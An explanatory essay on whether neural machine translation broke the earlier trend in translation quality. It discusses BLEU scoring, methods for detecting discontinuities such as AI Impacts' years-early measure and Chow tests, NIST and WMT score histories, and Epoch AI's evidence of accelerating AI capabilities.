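# Did deep learning break the trend in machine translation and natural language processing?

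## What is being asked, and what would count as a break?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. It belongs to natural language processing, the wider field that also covers tasks such as answering questions and recognising when two sentences mean the same thing. For roughly a decade from 2005, the best translation systems relied on statistics drawn from large collections of text that people had already translated. Around 2015, deep learning began to overtake them. Deep learning means training neural networks (programs with many layers of simple connected units) by adjusting the strength of the connections until the outputs match known examples. Nobody disputes that deep learning overtook the older methods, but people disagree about whether it made computers improve at language any faster than they already were.

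In January 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin examined that question in a blog post, *Performance Trends in AI*. She collected published scores over time for games, image recognition, speech recognition, translation and other language tasks, and asked whether deep learning systems scored above the earlier trend in each. She found a sudden improvement in image and speech recognition but not in chess or Go, and Atari games had no earlier record to compare with. She called translation unclear because the scores she could find came from different contests and were not comparable. On the other language tasks with a long enough history to plot, she saw steady improvement and no sign that deep learning had exceeded the trend. She later corrected a remark about image recognition slowing down, but did not change her conclusions about language. Eckersley and Nasser merged her data into their own collection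 in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a project of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Constantin also offered an explanation, which she labelled speculative, that deep learning may suit sensory data such as images and sound better than symbols. She thought that the networks then standard for images resembled the sensory parts of the brain, and she wondered whether people do things with concepts and principles that this kind of pattern-finding cannot do. That might be a common reason why language tasks remained hard to automate. The explanation depends on the contrast between sensory and language tasks in her results, which disappears if language tasks also broke from their trends.

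One reader objected to that contrast, arguing that translation is itself language processing and that no task needs more understanding of language. The reader also called BLEU, the automatic score behind most of Constantin's translation figures, a cheap and imperfect substitute for human judgement. Human raters had placed Google's new neural system closer to human translators than the old system on every language pair in the company's chart. The complaint about categories seems right. The complaint about BLEU is fair too, but the human ratings do not settle whether there was a break. The chart compares one new system with one old system, so it shows the size of only a single step. To call that step unusual, we would need to know how large the earlier steps were on the same human scale.

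Specialists disagreed too. In *Deep Learning Takes on Translation*, a 2017 news report in Communications of the ACM, Salim Roukos of IBM, one of BLEU's inventors, credited deep learning with "step-function" improvements in images and speech. He thought the gain in translation had so far been smaller, and said "the jury is still out". Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, called the same change a revolution. In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), Saphra, Cho and colleagues wrote that neural translation had abruptly ended a decade of growth for the statistical approach.

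Some of this disagreement is about what has to change suddenly to count as a break. LeCun was struck by how quickly an idea from basic research became the industry standard. Saphra and colleagues do claim abrupt gains in performance, but their history of translation mostly describes how neural systems displaced older ones, sweeping the annual competitions within two years while research on the older kind faded. A new method can displace an old one that fast while scores keep rising at the usual rate, as long as it is the one that delivers the next ordinary improvement.

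### How researchers keep score

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring method. It includes a test set, a collection of examples that developers are supposed to keep out of a system's training so that the score reflects ability on new material. A benchmark series lists, in order of date, each published score that beat all earlier ones on the same test.

Such series tend to be short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, points out that individual benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that systems get close to the top score and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Translation's annual competition, WMT, also issues new test sets each year, so its winning scores from successive years do not strictly form a series.

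The usual score in translation is BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001. A program compares the machine's output with one or more reference translations by humans and counts the runs of words they share. A run of *n* consecutive words is an n-gram. For each length from one word to four, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, since otherwise an output consisting of "the" seven times over would have perfect precision on single words. The score is then

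BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter, with *c* the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference reads "the minister left the meeting before the vote", and the machine produces "the minister left the meeting before a vote". Seven of the output's eight words match, as do five of its seven pairs, four of its six triples and three of its five four-word sequences. The product of those fractions is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. The two sentences are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty and the output scores 71. An output that stopped at "the minister left the meeting" would have perfect precision for sequences of every length, but the brevity penalty would cut its score to 55.

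Two other outputs for the same sentence show why the reader complained. "The minister left the meeting before the war" scores 84 despite getting the meaning wrong, while "The minister walked out before members voted" is a good translation but scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. In practice, the program pools its counts over a whole test set, so many of these errors even out. BLEU stayed in use much longer than Roukos and his colleagues expected. He told Communications of the ACM that they had expected a better measure within three to five years because BLEU works poorly on single sentences.

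A BLEU score also means little outside the test that produced it, because it depends on the language pair, the number of reference translations, and even how the software splits text into words. Two systems that score 30 in different contests may be of quite different quality. This is the main reason Constantin could not draw a trend line through her translation scores.

### Phrase-based and neural translation

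Phrase-based translation was the leading approach before neural networks. A program goes through a large collection of sentences paired with human translations, finds which short runs of words in the two languages correspond, and stores the pairs in a table with their frequencies. To translate a new sentence, the system splits it into pieces, looks up possible translations for each, and searches for the most probable way to combine them.

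That probability has two parts. If *x* is the source sentence and *y* a candidate translation, then

Pr(y | x) ∝ Pr(y) × Pr(x | y)

The last term, the translation model, measures how well the candidate matches the source, and the program can estimate it only from translated text. Pr(y), the language model, measures how plausible the candidate is as a sentence of the target language, regardless of the source. Any text in that language can train it, so it could grow very large. Saphra and colleagues recount that by 2007 Google had a language model trained on 2 trillion words and word-like units. A related family of systems, syntax-based translation, used grammatical structure as well as flat phrases. The term conventional translation covers both families.

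Neural translation uses one network, trained on pairs of sentences, to map the source to the target without a phrase table. In the design that took over around 2015, an encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to produce the translation word by word. At each step, a mechanism called attention picks out the portion of the source most useful for the next word. Training adjusts all of these parts together, whereas the builders of a phrase-based system estimated its components separately and then combined them.

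### No break, a jump, a change of slope

Judging whether neural translation broke the trend requires a trend line, which shows the scores we would expect if progress continued at its earlier rate. A break is any clear departure from that line, and departures can take different shapes. In the invented scores below, the old method gains 2 points a year up to year 4, and a new method arrives in year 5.

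| Year | No break | Jump | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 | 28 | 36 | 28 |
| 6 | 30 | 38 | 33 |
| 7 | 32 | 40 | 38 |
| 8 | 34 | 42 | 43 |

If there is no break, the new method wins every contest from year 5 onward, but scores keep following the old trend line. If there is a jump, the score rises 10 points in year 5 and then resumes its old pace, so the new method stays 8 points above the trend line. This lead is equivalent to 4 years of progress, because the new method scores 36 in year 5 and the trend line would have reached 36 in year 9. If the slope changes, the score doesn't jump in year 5, but it gains 5 points a year from then on, so its lead over the trend line keeps growing.

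Somebody looking at these figures in year 5 could not tell the change of slope from no break, and somebody with scores only for years 4 and 8 could not tell it from the jump, because the change of slope and the jump end a point apart. Real scores also vary from test to test, which makes both mistakes more likely.

History has examples of each shape, and *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, collected many of them. The group measures a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years early a result came. Land speed records show something close to a pure change of slope. They rose by about 1.8 miles an hour per year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, but no car came more than ten years early when measured against one straight line through the whole record. Superconductors show both a jump and a change of slope. A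 material found in 1987 raised the highest known working temperature by 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the pace afterwards went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

AI has also produced a more recent mixed case. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of what AI models can do, using data from 2023 onward. On three of the four, two separate straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

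The threshold for counting a gain as a jump is partly a matter of convention. AI Impacts records only gains worth at least ten years of earlier progress. Even AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, does not meet that threshold when measured against the previous two years of the contest, yet Constantin's case for a jump in image recognition centres on that result. A finding of "no jump" in translation therefore means little unless the threshold is stated.

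### Time, data and computing power

Constantin plotted progress against date in most of her charts. It can also be plotted against the amount of training data or computing power a system used, and a break on one of these charts may not appear on another.

If each doubling of the training data had added 2 points with the old method, and developers had doubled their data once a year, the table's 10-point jump in year 5 would equal the gain from five doublings. If developers trained the new system on 32 times as much data as the year before, its result would lie exactly on the old line once the chart showed data instead of dates. In that case, the change in year 5 was in how much data developers were willing or able to use.

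The assumption in that example is close to how translation behaves. According to Saphra and colleagues, BLEU has risen with the logarithm of training data in every era of the field, so each equal step in the score requires another doubling of the data. They trace the pattern back to a slide that Franz Och of Google showed at a workshop in 2005, when the systems were statistical. They also argue that a new method can change the rate of return, so that each doubling adds more points than before. Such a gain would show up as a break when scores are plotted against data, but it might not show up when they are plotted against time if developers happened to be running short of new text in the same years.

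Constantin faced this problem herself. She relayed AI policy researcher Miles Brundage's argument that AlphaGo, a deep learning program that plays Go, was not much of a surprise given how much more hardware, data and effort went into it. She also conceded that even the jumps in images and speech might be no larger than the extra processing power would have produced.

Which chart to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know when computers will reach a certain level needs the chart that plots progress by date, regardless of whether the gains came from better ideas or bigger budgets. Crediting deep learning as a method requires a comparison at equal data and equal computing power, which published records seldom allow.

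### Why forecasters care

Much thinking about future AI extrapolates from past trends. If new methods usually keep to the existing trend, because each one arrives about when the last one stops producing gains, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what the next method will be. But if they often bring jumps, the same forecast can be wrong by decades, and there may be less warning before AI systems acquire important abilities. AI Impacts says it studies the subject for this reason, and that the answer affects which research and other preparations are worth doing now.

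In its own tally, 20 of 38 technological trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 contained one of a hundred years or more that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. The researchers picked those trends because they suspected jumps in them, so the proportions are better read as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Only two of the areas they examined, image recognition and chess, concern AI performance. Language adds a case in which the method changed at a fairly exact date and scores are available from before and after.

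## How is a break measured when there are only a few data points?

When AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, it used a calculation simple enough to do by hand. For each new record, the researchers work out how long the earlier rate of progress would have taken to produce the same gain, then subtract the time that actually passed:

years early = (new score − last score) / past yearly rate − years since the last score

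In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units is a gain of 200, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took 5 years to arrive, so it came 95 years early. A result at least 10 years early counts as a substantial jump, and one at least 100 years early counts as a large jump. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once shows no jump.

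Estimating the past rate takes most of the judgement. The researchers first decide whether the earlier scores follow a straight line or an exponential curve, leaning towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. They then choose which stretch of the record to use and take the average yearly gain between its first and last scores. They need at least two earlier points, and they skip points where they suspect earlier records are missing. When progress seems to have sped up for good, they start a new trend only at the third point, because it takes two surprising results in a row to change what they expect next.

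The choice of trend line can determine whether a jump appears. AI Impacts counted eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed the usual linear or exponential growth. All eleven disappeared when it assumed a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Land speed records show no jump against one straight line, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years if the record is split into several lines.

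### What the calculation misses

The formula doesn't account for noise, the random variation that makes a score slightly better or worse than the system's true performance. Researchers allow for noise only at the end, when they judge whether the earlier record was regular enough for the new point to be a clear departure. AI Impacts calls jumps that pass this test robust. Only 20 of its 88 substantial jumps passed, so most of the 88 could plausibly have come from trends that were hard to extrapolate.

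Noise matters most when the earlier record is short. Suppose translation scores are really rising by 2 BLEU a year, but each score is typically off by 0.7. With only two earlier scores, a year apart, the measured rate could easily be 1 or 3. If a new system then gains 10 points in a year, it is 9 years early on the low estimate and 2.3 years early on the high one. An unlucky pair of scores could put the past rate at 0.5, which would make the same system 19 years early. The formula divides by the past rate, so underestimating that rate can greatly inflate the result.

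The formula also misses changes of slope, because it measures each step separately. In the invented scores used earlier to show a change of slope, the new method reached 28 in year 5 and then gained 5 points a year instead of 2. The score for year 6 is 1.5 years early. If the researchers keep a single trend, the next two scores are only 0.9 and 0.7 years early, because the fast years have already raised the average yearly gain. By year 8 the new method is 4.5 years ahead of the old trend line, though no single step was more than 1.5 years early. AI Impacts notes marked changes in the growth rate separately from its count of jumps.

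Ten years is also a very demanding threshold in a fast-moving field. If scores normally rise by 2 BLEU a year, a system would have to gain 22 points in one year to be ten years ahead of the trend. A gain half that size would astonish people who work on translation, but it would not count as a substantial jump under this method.

### AlexNet and the choice of scale

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the method to the shortest record the method allows. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, so there were only two earlier winning scores when AlexNet entered in 2012. The best programs mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%.

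To turn those three numbers into years, we have to decide what would have changed steadily without AlexNet. It might be the error rate, falling by the same number of percentage points each year. It might be the logarithm of the error rate, in which case programs would remove the same fraction of their remaining mistakes each year. Or it might be 1 divided by the error rate, which is the number of images a program labels per mistake.

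| Quantity assumed to change steadily | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Logarithm of error rate (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 1 / error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

AI Impacts finds the last two assumptions more plausible, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The contest results are not enough to choose among the three curves, since each can pass exactly through two points.

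The short record is at least as serious a problem as the choice of scale. On the plain error rate, AlexNet would have been 6.4 years early if the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, and 1.5 years early if it had been one point lower. That difference is larger than the difference from switching among all three scales. AlexNet is less than ten years early in all these cases, but there is too little data to support a more exact figure.

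The choice of scale can also turn an apparent slowdown into steady progress. Constantin originally wrote that image recognition was slowing down, but reversed that claim once she used the logarithm of the error rate. For example, if the error rate falls from 16% to 8%, 4% and 2% in successive years, the yearly gains shrink from 8 to 4 to 2 percentage points, but the error rate halves each year, so its logarithm falls in a straight line.

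BLEU has no equally natural correction. The distance from 100 is not an error rate, because a good translation can score far below 100. Fitting a trend line to BLEU scores therefore means assuming that a one-point gain is the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

### Fitting a jump and a slope together

Statisticians usually handle noise with a regression, which fits a line to all the scores at once and uses their scatter around it to judge how much could be chance. A regression that allows for both kinds of break looks like this:

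score = a + b × t + J × D + S × D × (t − t₀) + noise

Here *t* is the year and t₀ is the first year of the new method. *D* is 0 before t₀ and 1 from t₀ on. The old trend line is a + b × t. *J* is the size of the jump in year t₀, and *S* is the change in the yearly rate. A computer chooses *a*, *b*, *J* and *S* to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the formula and the actual scores.

Suppose there are five yearly scores before the new method and five after, with noise of 0.7 BLEU. A slope's uncertainty, or standard error, depends on the noise and on how widely the years are spread. The years in each segment lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from the middle one, and the squares of those distances add up to 10. Each slope therefore has a standard error of 0.7/√10, or 0.22 BLEU a year. *S* is the difference between two such slopes, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.31 BLEU a year.

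By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With ten scores and four fitted numbers, the estimate of *S* must be at least 2.45 times its standard error, or about 0.8 BLEU a year. A real change of 0.8 would pass this test only about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The real change would have to be a little over 1 BLEU a year for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

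The same calculation for other lengths shows how quickly the test improves with more data:

| Yearly scores before and after | Smallest significant change of slope (BLEU a year) | Smallest significant jump (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

With three scores on each side of the break, the test would usually fail to detect a rise in the field's pace from 1 to 3 BLEU a year. A result of "no significant change" in such a short series is therefore very weak evidence that nothing changed.

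With five scores on each side of the break and an old rate of 1 BLEU a year, the regression can detect a jump worth about two years of progress. AI Impacts counts only jumps worth at least ten years, so the regression may find clear evidence of a break that AI Impacts would leave out. The regression tests only whether a departure from the trend is larger than the noise, and such a departure can still be small by the standards of technological history, which the ten-year threshold is meant to reflect.

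### Choosing the date after seeing the scores

The calculation above takes the break date as known. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published what became the standard test for that situation. It compares how well one unbroken line fits the scores with how well a broken line fits them:

F = [(R₁ − R₂) / q] / [R₂ / (n − p)]

R₁ is the total squared error left by the single line, R₂ is the total left by the broken one, and *n* is the number of scores. The broken line has *p* fitted terms, *q* more than the single line. Those extra terms mean it always fits at least as well, so *F* has to exceed a threshold before the improvement counts as evidence.

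Chow's threshold is valid only if the researcher picks the break date without looking at the scores. A researcher who tries every possible date and reports the best one has several chances of a false alarm. Ten yearly scores, with at least three on each side of the break, allow five possible dates. If the five tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. The real figure is lower because the tests share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%.

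In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how much stricter the test has to be when the researcher searches for the date of the break. For one extra term in a long series, the threshold for *F* rises from about 4 to about 9. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to series that may contain several breaks, with both their number and dates unknown.

In translation, researchers can choose the break date without looking at the scores, since we know roughly when neural systems entered the competitions. This makes Chow's test defensible, but only if they fix the year beforehand and use it for every language pair. Moving the date by a year wherever that makes the break look sharper is another way of searching the scores for a break date.

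The records in a benchmark series are also not independent of each other. A record can only go up, so lucky results stay in the series and unlucky ones are left out. A lucky record makes the gain before it look too large and the gain after it look too small. Teams also build on each other's systems, so whatever made one record unusual often carries over to the next. A regression that treats these scores as independent will usually understate the uncertainty.

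The best score also tends to rise with the number of competitors. If five equally good teams enter a contest with noise of 0.7 BLEU, the best score will be about 0.8 above their true level on average, just by chance. With twenty teams, it will be about 1.3 above. A fashionable method that attracts many more teams can therefore raise the record by half a point even if nobody has built a better system.

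### Testing the method on simulated progress

Epoch AI's work on recent AI models is a good example of current practice. It has many more scores to work with than the translation competitions offer, but they come from different tests of very different difficulty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the researchers put them on one scale by estimating a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, along with a number α for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise:

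expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. Near the top of a benchmark, each extra unit of capability removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining errors, so the capability scale there is close to the log-error scale that Constantin adopted. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

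To test whether they could detect an acceleration, the researchers simulated models whose capabilities rose steadily until a chosen date and then twice as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the simulated benchmarks and estimated the capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was sufficiently steeper than the slope before it.

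With a realistic amount of noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average.

The procedure detected accelerations quickly, but it also raised many false alarms. When the researchers ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the procedure caught every one, about three alarms in five would still be false. The researchers recommend using it to flag cases for closer study, which seems right, and say it should not settle the question alone. They simulated only the simplest case, a single sharp bend, and acknowledge in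 a post about the paper on Epoch AI's website that real accelerations may be more gradual.

On the real scores from 2023 onward, the procedure placed a bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to 1.7 and the bend moved to mid-2024.

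### How firm is the 2024 break?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined the same period using the index itself, with data from December 2021 to December 2025. The analysts kept only the models that set a new record, which left 17 data points, and tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

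The bent line scored better than the straight one on AIC and BIC, two standard measures for comparing fits, even after their penalties for its extra terms. The analysts then redrew the data at random 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on particular models. The bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the redrawn sets and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for its date was March 2023 to August 2024. So even with 17 records drawn from dozens of benchmarks, the date was uncertain by more than a year.

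We can also calculate Chow's *F* from the published figures. The bent line explains 96.5% of the variation in the records and a single straight line explains about 94%, which gives an *F* of about 10. This is far above the threshold of 4.6 that would apply if the analysts had fixed the date in advance, but only slightly above Andrews's threshold of about 9 for a date found by searching. Andrews's threshold is only a rough guide because it assumes a long series, and this one has just 17 points, all of them records. On the data to December 2025, the evidence for a break was good but not overwhelming.

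The analysts had compared the bent line only with a straight one and left smooth acceleration for later. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted well, as did separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The results therefore strengthen the case that progress sped up, but they don't settle whether it did so at one moment.

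Companies now release models more often, and in a series of records, a burst of releases can look like faster progress or give one period too much weight in the fit. To check for this, the analysts repeated their tests with a value for every day, taken from a line between consecutive records, and the main conclusions held.

The most recent analysis, by Epoch AI, uses data up to 1 September 2026. Its trend line for the record among reasoning models rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The new line starts about 4.7 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. That is far too small to be a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard, so nearly all of the break is a change of slope.

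These figures may also explain why the earlier analysis put the break in April, five months before the first reasoning models came out. That analysis allowed the line to bend but not to jump. If scores did jump slightly in September, the line would have to start bending earlier to reach the higher scores.

The break was hard to see when it began. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series, scored 136.6 in September 2024. That was within the 90% range of about 127 to 138 given by the fitted trend for non-reasoning models. Three months later, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, clearly above the range's new upper limit of about 139. Nobody could have calculated these exact ranges at the time, because the fit uses models released up to February 2025.

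By late 2026 the faster growth itself looks secure. It has lasted two years, and it appears whether the analysts split the data by date or by type of model. Epoch AI found that progress on a different kind of measure also sped up in 2024, by about 40%. That measure, from the research organisation METR, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete.

The size of the change is less certain, partly because it depends on the scale. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine how far apart its points are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives this objection some support, since a formula with straight sides predicted scores about as well as one with a smooth curve. The size also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic's version of the index differs from Epoch AI's, and Todd, in *Are the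 last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that this may be because Anthropic's includes more programming and fewer difficult mathematics problems.

The scope of the break is also uncertain. The three measures that sped up in the April 2026 report mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

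*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, asks whether the model was a temporary boost or the start of a further acceleration. Under AI Impacts' third-point rule, one model would not be enough to establish a new rate. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, a single straight line still fits the records reasoning models have set since 2024.

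## How large was the step from phrase-based to neural translation?

Constantin's figures seem to show machine translation getting worse. The best Arabic-to-English system scored 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.40 in 2012, on a version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1. If translation had really been declining before neural networks arrived, almost any improvement afterwards would count as a break in the trend.

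Both scores come from evaluations by NIST, the US government's standards institute, but the tests were different. NIST (2008) lists Google first with 47.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The later figure probably refers to a new set of documents that NIST used in two versions. In NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012), the best scores on those versions are 41.3 and 39.3. In the same results, a 2012 system from the research company BBN scored 40.9 on one version of the new set and 49.5 on an older set. The choice of documents alone changed its score by 8.6 points, which is more than the decline Constantin found.

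The comparison also mixes training conditions. Google's 47.7 came from a track that let teams train on any data. With restricted data, which the 2012 Arabic teams also had to use, Google scored 45.6. NIST also changed its brevity penalty between the two evaluations, but that seems to have changed Google's score by only about 0.3 points.

### The trend before neural translation

NIST had prepared for this problem. In 2008 it gave teams a second set of documents, which they translated and then deleted, so that it could use the same documents again in later years. NIST (2009) rescored the 2008 entries with the new brevity penalty to make the years comparable. The best scores from this "progress test" are the nearest thing to a clean benchmark series from before neural translation:

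| Translation into English | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Arabic | 41.9 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 1.9 |
| From Chinese | 30.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 0.8 |

Scores were rising in both languages, and the Arabic scores rose at almost exactly the same rate before and after 2009. The rates themselves are less certain. The 2012 history covers only teams that entered that year and at least one earlier year, which leaves out Google. In the ordinary 2008 test, Google was 2.2 points ahead of BBN with the same training data. If Google had a similar lead on the reused documents, the Arabic record rose by about 1.4 points a year instead of 1.9. But comparing BBN's 2008 and 2012 entries also understates the rise, because only the 2008 entry combined the output of several systems.

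NIST also used four reference translations for each sentence, which gives a system more chances to match a phrase and raises its BLEU score. A BLEU point at NIST is therefore not equivalent to one at WMT, which normally uses one reference.

Human judgements could not fill the gap at the time. WMT's judges ranked five translations from best to worst, which could identify a year's winner but not show whether it was better than the winner five years before. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues complained in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (2012) that the field had no way to compare systems across years, and pointed out that the judges were agreeing less. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between judges fell from 0.44 in 2010 to 0.28 in 2012.

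Two years later the same group tried to measure the trend directly. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) took the best WMT entries from 2007 and 2012 for seven language pairs and had judges recruited online rate old and new translations in the same evaluation. The judges saw one translation at a time and rated it on a 100-point scale. For fluency, they rated how far they agreed that the text was good English, or whichever language it was in. For adequacy, they compared its meaning with that of a human translation. They didn't see the original sentence, so they needed to know only the language of the translation.

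The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless judges, and discarded the ratings of anyone who did not reliably rate these lower than the undamaged versions. Only a little over half the judges passed, but they supplied 140,000 of the 220,000 ratings. About 99% of the judges who passed were also consistent when they saw the same translations again.

The two years had different test sets, and the 2012 set was harder. To correct for this, the researchers ran one up-to-date benchmark system on both sets and added the difference in its scores:

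five-year gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (benchmark on 2007 set − benchmark on 2012 set)

| Average of seven language pairs | Best 2007 | Best 2012 | Correction for difficulty | Five-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 53.5 | 58.0 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Adequacy | 54.0 | 56.0 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| BLEU | 25.6 | 27.7 | 11.4 | 13.5 |

On the human scales, translation improved by about 2 points a year. But more than half of that comes from the correction, so the result depends heavily on the benchmark system. For Czech to English, that system scored 52.3 BLEU on the 2007 set and 25.0 on the 2012 set, a far bigger fall than for any other pair, even though the test sentences were the same in every language. Graham and colleagues suggest that harder text causes more trouble in languages that are already difficult to translate. Alternatively, the benchmark system may have been trained on some of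 the 2007 sentences, which had been public for years by then. If so, the correction is too large, and the field was improving more slowly than estimated.

English to German matters most here because it has the best record of the changeover to neural translation. On the 2007 test set, the best 2007 entrant scored 14.6 BLEU and the benchmark system scored 23.6. The benchmark paper appeared in April 2014, so counting the system as a 2014 one gives a rise of 9 points in seven years, or 1.3 a year.

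Those 9 points barely showed in the human ratings. Judges rated the benchmark 2.0 points higher than the 2007 entrant for adequacy and 1.4 points lower for fluency. After the correction for difficulty, English to German had the smallest five-year gain of all seven pairs, at 2.9 points for adequacy and none for fluency. An increase of 1.3 BLEU a year is therefore a generous estimate of how fast translation into German was improving, but it is still useful as an upper figure for the earlier trend in BLEU scores.

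### The changeover from 2015 to 2017

Neural systems began to win competitions in 2015, first at IWSLT, an annual contest in translating speech. *Neural Machine Translation*, a set of slides by Sennrich (2016), includes an analysis by Bentivogli and colleagues of that year's results. People corrected each system's output, and the researchers counted the edits. Excluding moved words, the phrase-based system's output needed 28.3 edits per hundred words and the neural system's needed 21.7. The neural system was also much better at word order, with 1.5 moves per hundred words compared with 3.5 for the phrase-based system.

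At WMT the same year, the University of Montreal's neural system was competitive but not dominant, according to a second talk by Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh, *Neural Machine Translation* (2018). At the next WMT, his group's neural system took first place, alone or in a tie, in six of the eight directions it entered. In the table below, a rank such as 1–2 means that the systems in those places tied in the human evaluation. The table compares the group's BLEU scores with the highest among the entries whose names mark them as phrase-based or syntax-based.

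| WMT16 direction | Edinburgh neural: human rank | Edinburgh neural: BLEU | Best conventional: BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1 | 34.2 | 30.6 | +3.6 |
| German to English | 1 | 38.6 | 35.1 | +3.5 |
| English to Czech | 1 | 25.8 | 23.6 | +2.2 |
| Czech to English | 1 | 31.4 | 30.4 | +1.0 |
| English to Romanian | 1–2 | 28.1 | 26.8 | +1.3 |
| Romanian to English | 1–2 | 33.9 | 35.2 | −1.3 |
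| English to Russian | 2–5 | 26.0 | 24.0 | +2.0 |
| Russian to English | 4–5 | 28.0 | 27.6 | +0.4 |

The average lead is 1.6 BLEU, and English to German has the largest, so results for German make the switch look more dramatic than it was across the whole competition. The winner from English to Russian was a program built on hand-written rules, not a neural or statistical system. It scored only 22.3 BLEU, another sign that BLEU favours some kinds of system over others. Edinburgh did not enter its neural system for Finnish, but its phrase-based system shared first place from Finnish to English.

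WMT also collected 100-point ratings in 2016, much like those of Graham and colleagues. They allow a rough answer to a question that rankings cannot settle, which is how many years of ordinary progress the neural lead was worth. Sennrich compares his system with an online translation service that the organisers called Online-B, for four languages into English:

| Translation into English | Fluency: online service | Fluency: neural | Adequacy: online service | Adequacy: neural |
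|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Czech | 64.6 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| From German | 68.4 | 77.5 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| From Romanian | 66.7 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| From Russian | 67.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 71.1 |

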